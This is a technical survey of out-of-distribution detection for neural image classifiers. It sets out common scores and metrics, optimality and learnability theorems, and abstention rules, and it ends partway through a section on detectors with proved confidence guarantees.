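# Theoretical justification and empirical performance of out-of-distribution detection methods

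## What OOD detectors do and what kinds of justification they have

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. For example, an image classifier whose ten classes are all animals has no class for a photograph of a street sign and no option to reject it, so it labels the photograph as one of the ten animals, quite possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector is an added component that separately accepts the photograph or flags it so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over.

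Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Most image benchmarks use a cruder rule that counts an image as OOD if it shows a class absent from training. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, a picture of an apple is OOD. The two rules can give different results. A blurry photograph of a dog may look unlike anything in the training data, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a large shared benchmark of detectors, counts it as ID because "dog" is still one of the classes.

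Zhang and colleagues also report that earlier work, including theoretical papers, lacks a formal definition of OOD, and they propose one. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for every share δ below 1, some region contains more than δ of its probability and none of the training distribution's. This strict definition in effect rules out any overlap between the two, so images from a new hospital scanner that partly resemble the old ones would not count as OOD. The definition also applies to pairs of input and label, while a detector receives only the input. If the same ambiguous photograph is labeled "husky" in the training data and "wolf" in the OOD data, the pairs do not overlap even though the photographs do, so no detector can separate the two datasets perfectly.

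### From a classifier to a detector

A neural classifier passes an image through a series of layers. The activations of the last hidden layer are the image's features, a vector of 512 numbers in the ResNet-18 network and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. A final linear layer turns the features into logits, one number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

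A post-hoc detector computes a single number, the score, from the features or logits of a trained network, without retraining it. From here on, higher scores mean "more in-distribution" (ID), though some papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, use the opposite sign. The detector flags every input whose score falls below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of setting the threshold on ID data alone, typically so that 95% of ID inputs pass. This requires no knowledge of the OOD inputs, which developers rarely have.

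### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 5, 4 and 2, and three OOD inputs score 3, 1 and 0. Of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, only one is in the wrong order, the ID input that scores 2 and the OOD input that scores 3. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

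*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula for AUROC that counts ties as half a correct pair. It also proves that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, so only the order of the scores matters. This is useful for judging theories, because two detectors with very different derivations can turn out to be the same detector.

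FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of three ID inputs means accepting all three. The threshold is therefore 2, and the OOD input with score 3 is accepted, which gives an FPR95 of one third. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, reports a reduction in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Definitions vary, and Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class. That leaves AUROC unchanged, but taken literally it makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

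Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every OOD input.

Results also depend on which OOD inputs the tester picks. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues treat pictures of specific objects from two similar collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as near-OOD. They treat handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are too varied for such a clear division, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on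 them. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore means roughly "hard for current detectors".

### Five standard scores

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, φ for the features of the input, and u for the features rescaled to length 1.

| Score | Formula | Extra ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | none |
| Maximum logit | maxᵢ zᵢ | none |
| Energy score | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | none |
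| Mahalanobis score | maxᵢ −(φ − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − μᵢ) | mean features μᵢ of each class; one covariance matrix S for all classes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (negated) | −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖ | the k-th closest rescaled training features, u₍ₖ₎ |

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The method is based on the observation that OOD inputs tend to get lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ID inputs. The probabilities are poor measures of confidence. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for distinguishing that noise from real digits was still 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher.

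Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the baseline, maximum softmax probability, works poorly when many classes are similar. Given an ordinary photograph of one dog breed, a classifier may split the probability among several breeds, which gives the photograph a low score. In an invented example with the classes malamute, husky and cat, a photograph of a malamute gets logits of 10, 10 and 0, and a street sign gets 3, 0 and 0. The maximum softmax probability is 0.50 for the malamute and 0.91 for the sign, so it wrongly ranks the sign as more in-distribution. The maximum logits are 10 and 3, which rank the two correctly, although an OOD input can also have a large logit. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit for this reason and said they were not claiming a "mathematically innovative formulation".

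Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The name comes from physics, where the same expression with its sign reversed is a free energy. In the invented case, the score is 10.7 for the dog and 3.1 for the sign. The three logit-based scores are related by an identity: the log of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. For the dog, that is 10 − 10.7 = −0.7, the log of 0.50. Adding the same constant to every logit raises the maximum logit and the energy score equally, so their difference stays the same. The softmax probability therefore carries no information about the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues illustrate this loss with a single pair of images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number, whose softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99 and whose energy scores were 11.19 and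 7.11. They also argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but the identity alone does not establish this.

The two remaining scores measure distance in feature space. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which gives more weight than ordinary distance to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Sun and colleagues instead use the distance to the k-th closest training example, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Their method assumes only that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the training data, and nothing about the shape of the feature distribution.

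### Four kinds of justification

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers normally develop a detector. They train a model and freeze it, feed it OOD data, devise a score, and evaluate it. None of these steps requires a reason why the score should work. Most papers do give one, but the reasons vary enormously in strength. This report sorts them into four categories of its own: a guarantee, a derivation from an optimal decision rule, a statistical model with assumptions, and an intuition or no stated reason.

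A guarantee is a proved bound on a detector's errors under stated conditions. For example, the threshold can be the lowest score among 19 held-out ID inputs, with any input that scores below it flagged as OOD. If a new ID input is drawn independently from the same distribution as those 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it ranks last and is falsely flagged is at most 1 in 20. This proof works for any score, even a useless one, and doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

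Some theorems compare two detectors without bounding the errors of either, so they can hold even when both detectors are bad. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. It proves that LogitGap outperforms MCM, a softmax-based detector, when the softmax temperature (a number that divides the logits) exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998. For logits of ordinary size, the softmax is then so nearly linear that the two scores rank inputs almost identically, so the proved advantage could be very small.

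A derivation from an optimal decision rule begins with the question of what the best possible detector would compute. Bitterwolf and colleagues suppose that inputs come from a mixture of an ID and an OOD distribution. The best score is then the probability that the input x is ID:

p(ID | x) = p(x | ID) p(ID) / [p(x | ID) p(ID) + p(x | OOD) p(OOD)]

If the two sources are equally common and x is four times as dense under the ID distribution, this probability is 4/5. It rises whenever the likelihood ratio p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) rises, so ranking inputs by either quantity gives the same order. A network trained to tell ID examples from OOD examples estimates this probability directly. However, developers normally have to substitute some collection of other images for the out-distribution, p(x | OOD), and optimality is guaranteed only if the inputs encountered in use resemble that collection.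 Bitterwolf and colleagues add that their equivalences are asymptotic and that convergence to the optimum can be infinitely slow.

Lee and colleagues base the Mahalanobis score on the assumption that the features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They estimate the means and the covariance from the training data. Under this model, the log density of an input within a class is a constant minus half its squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean. The shared covariance makes the constant the same for every class, so ranking inputs by the score is the same as ranking them by their density under the best-fitting class. This derivation depends on the features being Gaussian in the assumed way, which has to be tested by measurement. The full method also changes each input slightly to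 raise its score and combines scores from several layers with fitted weights. These additions do not follow from the Gaussian model, so even this detector is partly a product of trial and error.

ASH, the activation-shaping method of Djurisic and colleagues, is justified by intuition. It sets the smallest activations in a late layer to zero, as many as 90% of them, and, depending on the variant, leaves the others unchanged, replaces them with a constant or scales them up. The remaining layers then process the altered features, and the detector computes the energy score as usual. The intuition is that large networks produce more detailed representations than their task requires, so simplifying them should reduce accuracy only slightly. This explains why the classifier remains accurate but not why OOD detection should improve, and after reporting their results Djurisic and colleagues ask why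 such radical changes help.

A single formula can have more than one kind of justification. Liu and colleagues support the energy score with an argument about input density. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the same formula from the optimal decision rule, for networks fine-tuned with OOD examples. ASH simply uses it as the default last step. Nearest-neighbour distance also has more than one justification. The method starts from the idea that OOD inputs lie far away, and Sun and colleagues' analysis connects it to the Bayes-optimal decision. So which of the four kinds a detector belongs to depends on the argument for using it in a given setting.

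One question is whether the kind of justification a detector has predicts its performance. Bitterwolf and colleagues think the field needs a solid theoretical basis to make further progress, and they observe that most papers focus on improving empirical results. But it is not obvious that detectors with more theoretical support should perform better, because a proof may cover only a weak claim, and a derivation may depend on an out-distribution that nobody has. There is probably also a selection effect. A score with no theory behind it is hard to publish without good benchmark results, so the unjustified detectors in the literature are likely to be the ones that did well on some benchmark.

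The other question is when a detector built on a statistical model is only a heuristic, meaning that its use rests on observed success and not on a justification whose assumptions hold. The derivation of the Mahalanobis score assumes Gaussian features, but the score can be computed for any features. If it separates ID from OOD inputs when the features are not Gaussian, the model may be close enough to the truth, or the score may work for a reason unrelated to the derivation. Real features are never exactly Gaussian, so requiring the assumptions to hold exactly would make every such detector a heuristic, while requiring only success would justify any model that happened to work. A usable criterion has to fall between these two, and where it falls depends on which failures the label "heuristic" is meant to identify.

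## Theorems on what any detector can achieve

If a developer knew exactly the density p(x) of the ID inputs and the density q(x) of the OOD inputs that the detector will receive, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about hypothesis tests, would give the best detector. It accepts an input when the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) is at least t, where t is the value that lets 95% of ID inputs through. No other detector that accepts at least 95% of ID inputs accepts a smaller share of OOD inputs.

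The proof is short. Call this region A, and let B be any other region that holds at least as much ID probability. Region A contains every input for which p(x) − t·q(x) is positive and none for which it is negative, so no region has a larger integral of that difference. Writing P and Q for the ID and OOD probability of a region,

P(A) − t·Q(A) ≥ P(B) − t·Q(B).

Since P(B) is at least P(A), Q(A) cannot exceed Q(B). The same argument works for any acceptance rate, not just 95%, so no other score has a lower FPR95 or a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio. If many inputs tie at the threshold, the detector may have to accept some of them at random. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, observe that work on OOD detection pursues this objective, explicitly or implicitly.

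### One score against two out-distributions

The lemma gives a different detector for each q. Suppose the ID inputs are single numbers from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is −|x|, which ranks inputs as their ID density does. In the first case, the OOD inputs come from N(0,10²). The likelihood ratio is 10·exp(−0.495x²), which falls as |x| grows, so −|x| is the optimal score. Its AUROC is the probability that a random ID number is closer to zero than a random OOD number. If the OOD standard deviation is σ, this probability is (2/π)·arctan σ, or about 0.94 when σ is 10.

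If the ID distribution stays the same but the OOD inputs come from N(0,0.1²) instead, the ratio is 0.1·exp(49.5x²), which rises with |x|. The optimal score is therefore |x|, and the AUROC of −|x| is now about 0.06.

The reversed score, |x|, reaches an AUROC of 0.94 against the narrow distribution, so the two optimal detectors are equally good by that metric. But their FPR95 differs greatly, with −|x| accepting about 16% of the wide OOD inputs and |x| accepting about 53% of the narrow ones.

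Every score without ties fails on some out-distribution. If the OOD inputs follow the same distribution as the ID inputs with the top tenth of scores, the AUROC is 0.05. Choosing a score therefore means assuming something about the out-distribution, even if the developer never states it. Bitterwolf and colleagues identify this assumption for the most obvious score, the ID density p(x). Ranking by p(x) is the same as ranking by p(x)/q(x) with a constant q, so the density is the optimal score for telling ID inputs from uniform noise. They see no reason to expect a detector that separates photographs from noise to also separate them from photographs of other things. Likelihood-ratio corrections for generative models, covered in a later section, replace the constant q with a second model's density.

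A developer who suspects two out-distributions can build a detector for a mixture of them. If half the OOD inputs come from the wide distribution and half from the narrow one, the likelihood ratio is highest near |x| = 0.43 and falls off on both sides. Ranking by this ratio gives an AUROC of about 0.92 against the mixture, slightly below the 0.94 that a specialised detector reaches against either component. However, this approach requires knowing both candidates, and it would fail on OOD inputs clustered near |x| = 0.43.

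### Learning from ID data alone

In practice, developers have ID examples but usually no sample from q. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when ID examples are enough. They adapt probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best available solution.

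In their terms, a domain is an ID distribution together with an out-distribution and the share α of OOD inputs at test time. A domain space is the set of domains under consideration. A hypothesis space is the set of functions that the algorithm may return, each of which assigns an input either to one of the K known classes or to an extra class for OOD. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of a function h on the test mixture. OOD detection is learnable if there are an algorithm and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the space,

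E[R(h returned from n ID examples)] − (lowest risk in the hypothesis space) ≤ ε(n).

One sequence has to serve all the domains, including domains that share an ID distribution and differ only in their OOD inputs.

Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition from this, called the linear condition. For every share α, the lowest achievable risk on the mixture must equal (1 − α) times the lowest achievable ID risk plus α times the lowest achievable OOD risk. Because the ID examples carry no information about α, the algorithm must return a function that is nearly optimal whether OOD inputs are rare or the great majority, so the function has to attain both minima at once.

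The condition fails when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Suppose the ID inputs all belong to one class and are uniform between 0 and 2, while the OOD inputs are uniform between 1 and 3. Accepting every input gives zero ID risk and flagging every input gives zero OOD risk, so the condition requires zero risk on every mixture. But half the ID inputs and half the OOD inputs lie between 1 and 2, where no detector can tell them apart. If the mixture is half ID and half OOD, the lowest possible error rate is 25%.

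The obstacle in this example is partly that the developer does not know α. A developer who knew that only a tenth of the inputs were OOD would accept the overlap. AUROC does not depend on α, but Fang and colleagues prove a parallel condition for learnability under AUROC. The best AUROC against a mixture of two out-distributions must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The two Gaussians violate this condition because the best AUROC against their mixture is 0.92, while the weighted average is 0.94. By this definition, OOD detection is not learnable even if the developer knows that the OOD inputs follow one of those two distributions. Yet the hedging score's AUROC is within about 0.03 of the optimum against either. A failure of learnability in this sense therefore rules out convergence to the optimum, but a very good detector may still exist.

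Fang and colleagues use these conditions to prove that if the domain space contains all domains, OOD detection is not learnable for any hypothesis space in which at least two functions differ on which inputs to flag. A similar theorem holds for AUROC. Learning can still be impossible when the domain space is restricted to domains whose ID and OOD supports (roughly, the regions where each kind of input can occur) do not overlap. The theorem for this case uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the functions in a hypothesis space can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally ensures learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but here it prevents learnability if, for each input, at least one function flags it and there is no limit on how many inputs a function can accept. A hypothesis space with finite VC dimension cannot represent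 every boundary that might separate ID from OOD inputs.

Learning becomes possible under further restrictions:

- If the set of possible inputs is finite and there is only one ID class, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the hypothesis space contains essentially every way of accepting some inputs and flagging the others. (The theorem assumes that accepting everything is an option and that every input can be flagged.)
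- If the domain space contains finitely many ID distributions, a compatibility condition is necessary and sufficient: for each ID distribution, a single function must come arbitrarily close to the lowest ID risk and to the lowest OOD risk for all the out-distributions paired with it.
- If an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout a bounded region, a hypothesis space of finite complexity that contains a perfect detector for each domain is enough.

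The result in the last case depends on the density bounds. An algorithm can choose the smallest acceptance region that contains all its training examples. The lower bound keeps ID inputs from being so sparse in part of their region that a large training set misses that part, and the upper bound keeps OOD inputs from concentrating in any small area the algorithm accepts by mistake.

Fang and colleagues also apply their theory to fully connected networks combined with the maximum softmax probability, ODIN's temperature-scaled softmax or the energy score. They prove that detection without overlap is learnable for some network size if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite, and they describe this as theoretical support for the three methods. Digital images satisfy this condition because they have a finite number of possible values, about 10^7,398 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels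 with 256 levels per channel. But the theorem concerns what some algorithm could achieve with a large enough network. It does not show that such an algorithm would return the network produced by the usual training to classify ID images. The support is also the same for all three scores, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

The theoretical support for nearest-neighbour distance is closer to the method's stated rationale. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection as the case where every OOD input lies more than some distance τ from the ID support. In this case, a nearest-neighbour detector converges to the optimum if the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable. They call it an open question whether detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with the ID data.

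### Letting the sample size depend on the data

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, attribute part of this pessimism to requiring one sample size to work for every domain. Under this requirement, which they call uniform learnability, there must be a number N for each tolerance ε and failure probability δ, fixed before any data arrive, such that N examples are enough in any domain. Non-uniform learnability instead lets the algorithm keep drawing ID examples and choose when to stop, as long as it eventually stops and then meets the same ε and δ.

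Far-OOD detection, for example, cannot be learned uniformly. Suppose the ID inputs are split equally among m small clusters that are far apart, and every OOD input is more than τ from all of them. A detector that accepts any input within τ of a training example never accepts an OOD input, however few examples it has. Its only errors are rejecting ID inputs from clusters with no training examples. After n examples, the expected share of ID inputs it rejects is about (1 − 1/m)ⁿ. Reducing this share to 1% takes about 460 examples for a hundred clusters and 4.6 million for a million clusters. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no single sample size N works for all domains.

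A non-uniform algorithm can still succeed without any OOD examples, because the only remaining error is flagging ID examples as OOD, which it can measure. It draws fresh ID examples, measures the share its current detector flags, and adds training data until that share is low enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri analyze several such assumptions. In the table, "bounded" means the developer knows an upper limit on the diameter of the ID support.

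| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | no | no |
| Supports are more than τ apart | yes | if bounded |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density is smooth | yes | if bounded |
| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex ID support, and the ID distribution has a density | yes | no, even if bounded |

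The negative result in the top row is stronger than the one Fang and colleagues proved, because it places no restriction on the hypothesis space. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps that might hold ID or OOD inputs, so a detector risks an error whether it accepts or flags inputs there. More ID examples still leave new gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule gets its expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every domain, which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD. Their proof also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough when a perfect detector exists. In the counterexample, each hypothesis accepts all the numbers from 0 to 1 except one, and all the OOD inputs sit at that one number. The VC dimension is 1 and a perfect detector always exists, but ID examples don't reveal which number to exclude.

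Assuming that a density is smooth helps with near-OOD inputs, the case that Fang and colleagues had left open. The assumption, Hölder continuity, limits how fast a density can change over a short distance. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero on the ID support, it must be small nearby, so a distance-based detector that accepts small balls around the training examples is safe. If the ID density is smooth, it must fall gradually to zero before the OOD region begins, so a density-based detector that accepts only regions of high estimated ID density is safe.

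If the ID distribution has a convex support, the natural detector accepts the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This detector fails if nearly all the ID inputs lie on the circumference of a circle. The hull is then a polygon that touches the circle only at training examples, so the detector flags almost every new ID input as OOD. An ID distribution with a density cannot concentrate on a boundary in this way.

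These results make detection from ID data look less hopeless, but they rely on assumptions in place of the missing OOD data. The algorithms take τ, or the smoothness condition's constants, as inputs, and a developer cannot estimate the distance to OOD inputs from ID data. Uniform guarantees may also require enormous samples. If the ID support fills a ball of diameter 10τ in the 512-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-18, covering it takes at least 5^512, or about 10^358, balls of radius τ. Real features presumably occupy a tiny part of such a ball, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and they leave identifying those properties to later work.

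### The best rule for a classifier that may abstain

In deployment, a system often has two reasons to withhold a prediction: the input may be OOD, or it may be an ID input that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule for both together. Let c_in be the cost of abstaining on an ID input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input, and let misclassifying an accepted ID input cost 1 − c_in − c_out. The optimal system abstains when

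(1 − c_in − c_out)·[1 − maxᵧ p(y | x, ID)] + c_out·q(x)/p(x) > c_in.

The left side is the expected cost of accepting x and the right side is the expected cost of abstaining, both divided by p(x). With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.4, if an input's most likely class has probability 0.9 and its ratio q/p is 0.3, the left side is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so the system predicts. If the class probability drops to 0.7 or the ratio rises to 0.5 while the other stays the same, the left side becomes 0.24 and the system abstains.

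When the classifier's mistakes carry no penalty, the rule reduces to the likelihood ratio of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When accepted OOD inputs carry no penalty, it reduces to a threshold on the maximum class probability, known as Chow's rule. Maximum class probability is also the standard baseline for OOD detection, but it lacks this justification there. Narasimhan and colleagues construct cases in which it carries no information about whether an input is OOD. Suppose two classes appear in training and a third does not. One input belongs to the three classes with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and another with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. A perfect classifier trained on the two known classes outputs 0.5 for each class on both inputs, so no threshold on its maximum probability can flag the second input and accept the first.

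Franc and colleagues reach a closely related result by a different formulation, which fixes a minimum share of accepted ID inputs and so does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Their optimal rule also thresholds a weighted sum of the classifier's expected loss on x and the ratio q(x)/p(x). This form conflicts with SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), an earlier rule by Xia and Bouganis that multiplies its two ingredients instead of adding them. The SIRC score is

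−(s_max − s₁)·(1 + exp(−b(s₂ − a))),

where s₁ measures the classifier's confidence, s_max is the upper limit of s₁, s₂ is an OOD score, and a and b are constants. Under the optimal rule, a given increase in q/p always offsets the same reduction in expected loss. Under SIRC the exchange rate varies from input to input. In the extreme case of full confidence, s₁ = s_max, the first factor is zero and SIRC gives the input its highest possible score whatever the value of s₂. The optimal rule would still abstain if q/p were large enough.

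Both groups turned the optimal rule into a plug-in method, which replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues showed experimentally how much the results depend on these estimates. They measured the area under a curve of risk against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better. With ImageNet as ID data and no OOD examples, they replaced the likelihood ratio with each of two existing OOD scores. The first, the residual, measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mainly vary. With the residual, the plug-in rule beat both versions of SIRC on five of eight OOD datasets, for example scoring 0.145 against 0.178 on the face images of CelebA. It lost on the other three, and on ImageNet-O it scored 0.378, worse than the plain maximum softmax probability at 0.325. With the second score, the L1 norm of the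 features, the plug-in rule lost to that baseline on all eight datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, the L1 version beat the corresponding version of SIRC on all five test sets of the main comparison.

Franc and colleagues estimated the ratio directly by training a simple classifier on the network's features to tell ID images from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. They drew the OOD images from the same datasets they tested on. The table gives their ImageNet results as the area, in percent, under a curve of risk against the share of ID inputs accepted, so lower is better. The two right-hand columns use existing OOD scores instead of the learned ratio, and show the best of the three combinations the paper lists for each rule.

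| OOD test set | Weighted sum, learned ratio | SIRC, learned ratio | Weighted sum, existing scores | SIRC, existing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 6.37 | 14.27 | 17.40 | 16.99 |
| NINCO | 7.44 | 12.67 | 13.37 | 12.96 |
| iNaturalist | 4.16 | 8.02 | 6.76 | 7.70 |
| Textures | 4.38 | 10.50 | 6.95 | 9.54 |
| OpenImage-O | 6.48 | 9.75 | 8.66 | 9.80 |

The weighted sum performs best on every dataset when it uses the learned ratio, but with existing scores it performs best on three datasets and SIRC does on two. So the provably optimal rule was reliably the best only when it had good estimates of the quantities in the proof, and those estimates came from samples of the OOD data.

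Even the large gaps on the left are partly due to the usual recipe for choosing SIRC's a and b, rather than to the form of the rule. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from clean OOD samples and compared the rules with and without tuning on the test data. On SSB-hard, tuning removed much of SIRC's deficit, cutting its figure from 13.24 to 6.59, while the weighted sum's fell only from 6.10 to 5.88. On NINCO, the tuned SIRC was marginally ahead, at 6.61 to 6.67. The derivation's explicit formula for the weights is a practical advantage, but a separate one from a better functional form.

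### Different theories, the same quantities

If a detector needs OOD examples, it can be trained on a stand-in collection of them. Several methods do this, with different rationales. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for OOD images. The background-class method adds a class K + 1 for OOD images. Energy fine-tuning pushes the energy scores of ID and OOD images towards separate targets. The simplest method trains a binary discriminator between ID and OOD images.

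Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each method would compute if training reached its optimum. The results can all be expressed using two quantities: D, the probability that the input is ID rather than from the training out-distribution, and C, the largest class probability given that the input is ID.

| Method | Score at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Binary discriminator | D |
| Background class, using the probability of "not background" | D |
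| Energy fine-tuning | ranks inputs as D does |
| Background class, using the largest known-class probability | D·C |
| Outlier exposure | D·(C − 1/K) + 1/K |

The energy result is the least obvious because the method is usually described in terms of physics and densities. Its training penalty grows with the square of the distance between an input's energy and the target. For an input that could be ID or OOD, the optimal energy is the average of the two targets, weighted by D and 1 − D. An input with D = 0.75 ends up three quarters of the way from the OOD target to the ID target, so the energy score is a rescaled D. This result does not support the post-hoc energy score.

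The last two scores in the table have similar formulas but can rank inputs differently. Suppose there are two classes, and one input has D = 0.9 and C = 0.6 while another has D = 0.6 and C = 0.85. The product D·C ranks the first input higher (0.54 versus 0.51), but the outlier-exposure score ranks the second higher (0.71 versus 0.59). Subtracting 1/K gives the classifier more weight in the outlier-exposure score, and the difference nearly vanishes when there are many classes.

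Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained most of these methods with the same architecture and schedule. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the FPR95 was 60.8% for an ordinary classifier, 19.5% for outlier exposure, between 19.3% and 19.6% for the background class, and 18.9% for a discriminator that shared its network with a classifier. Training with stand-in OOD data lowered the FPR95 by about forty points, and the choice of theory changed it by only about one. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 18.6% and the shared discriminator 19.6%.

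How a network estimates D also mattered more than most choices between formulas. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, a discriminator trained as a separate network had an FPR95 of 23.5%, four points worse than the shared discriminator, although both have the same optimum.

### Applying the theorems to a particular detector

A theorem that OOD detection is not learnable means that for every algorithm there is some domain in the space on which it does not converge to the optimum as required, but the theorem doesn't identify that domain. A hospital that wants to know whether its detector will catch images from a new scanner learns only that ID data and a general-purpose method cannot settle the question. This is still useful for judging papers that present a score as optimal for OOD detection. If a paper doesn't state an out-distribution or restrict the possible ones, the Neyman–Pearson lemma is enough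 to show that the claim is incomplete.

The conditions of positive theorems, by contrast, involve quantities that the developer cannot observe. Narasimhan and colleagues bound how far their plug-in rule falls short of the optimum by adding the average error in the estimated class probabilities to the average error in the estimate of D. Both averages weight ID and OOD inputs equally, so computing them requires a sample from the OOD distribution, and the problem is hard because the developer doesn't have one. Before deployment, a developer can use the bound to see which estimates to improve, but not to determine how good the detector is.

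A score that is optimal for one OOD distribution can do much worse on another. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a shared discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs. D is provably the optimal score for that pair of distributions, and the discriminator's FPR95 on held-out OpenImages photographs was 0.04%. On CIFAR-100 images, which were not in its training data, its FPR95 was 77.5%, worse than the 60.4% of an ordinary classifier trained without OOD data.

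## Detectors with proved guarantees and what the guarantees cover

To judge a guarantee, a developer needs to know which error it bounds, under which conditions, and whether the deployed system meets them. Most detectors with guarantees belong to one of two families. In the first, a classifier's confidence provably stays low in certain regions, which limits the OOD inputs it accepts there. In the second, the detector provably flags few ID inputs. Neither contradicts the impossibility theorems, because the first family needs OOD examples for training and the second doesn't bound how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

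### Low confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, some of them unbounded, and is linear within each. As an input moves outward through an unbounded region, the gaps between the logits keep growing in almost every direction, so the confidence approaches 100%.

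Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, correct this with a method called CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty). CCU adds two density models to the classifier, one fitted to ID images and one to a collection of OOD images, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians. With K classes and equal weight on the two sources, the probability of class y is

p(y | x) = [p(y | x, ID)·p(x | ID) + (1/K)·p(x | OOD)] / [p(x | ID) + p(x | OOD)].

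Let r be the estimated likelihood ratio p(x | ID)/p(x | OOD). Even if the classifier is fully confident, the combined confidence cannot exceed (1 + K·r)/(K·(1 + r)). With ten classes and r = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess. Training keeps every OOD Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest ID Gaussian. The OOD density therefore falls off more slowly, so r approaches zero with distance and the confidence approaches 1/K. CCU bounds the confidence over a whole ball around an input by computing r from an upper bound on the ID density in the ball and a lower bound on the OOD density.

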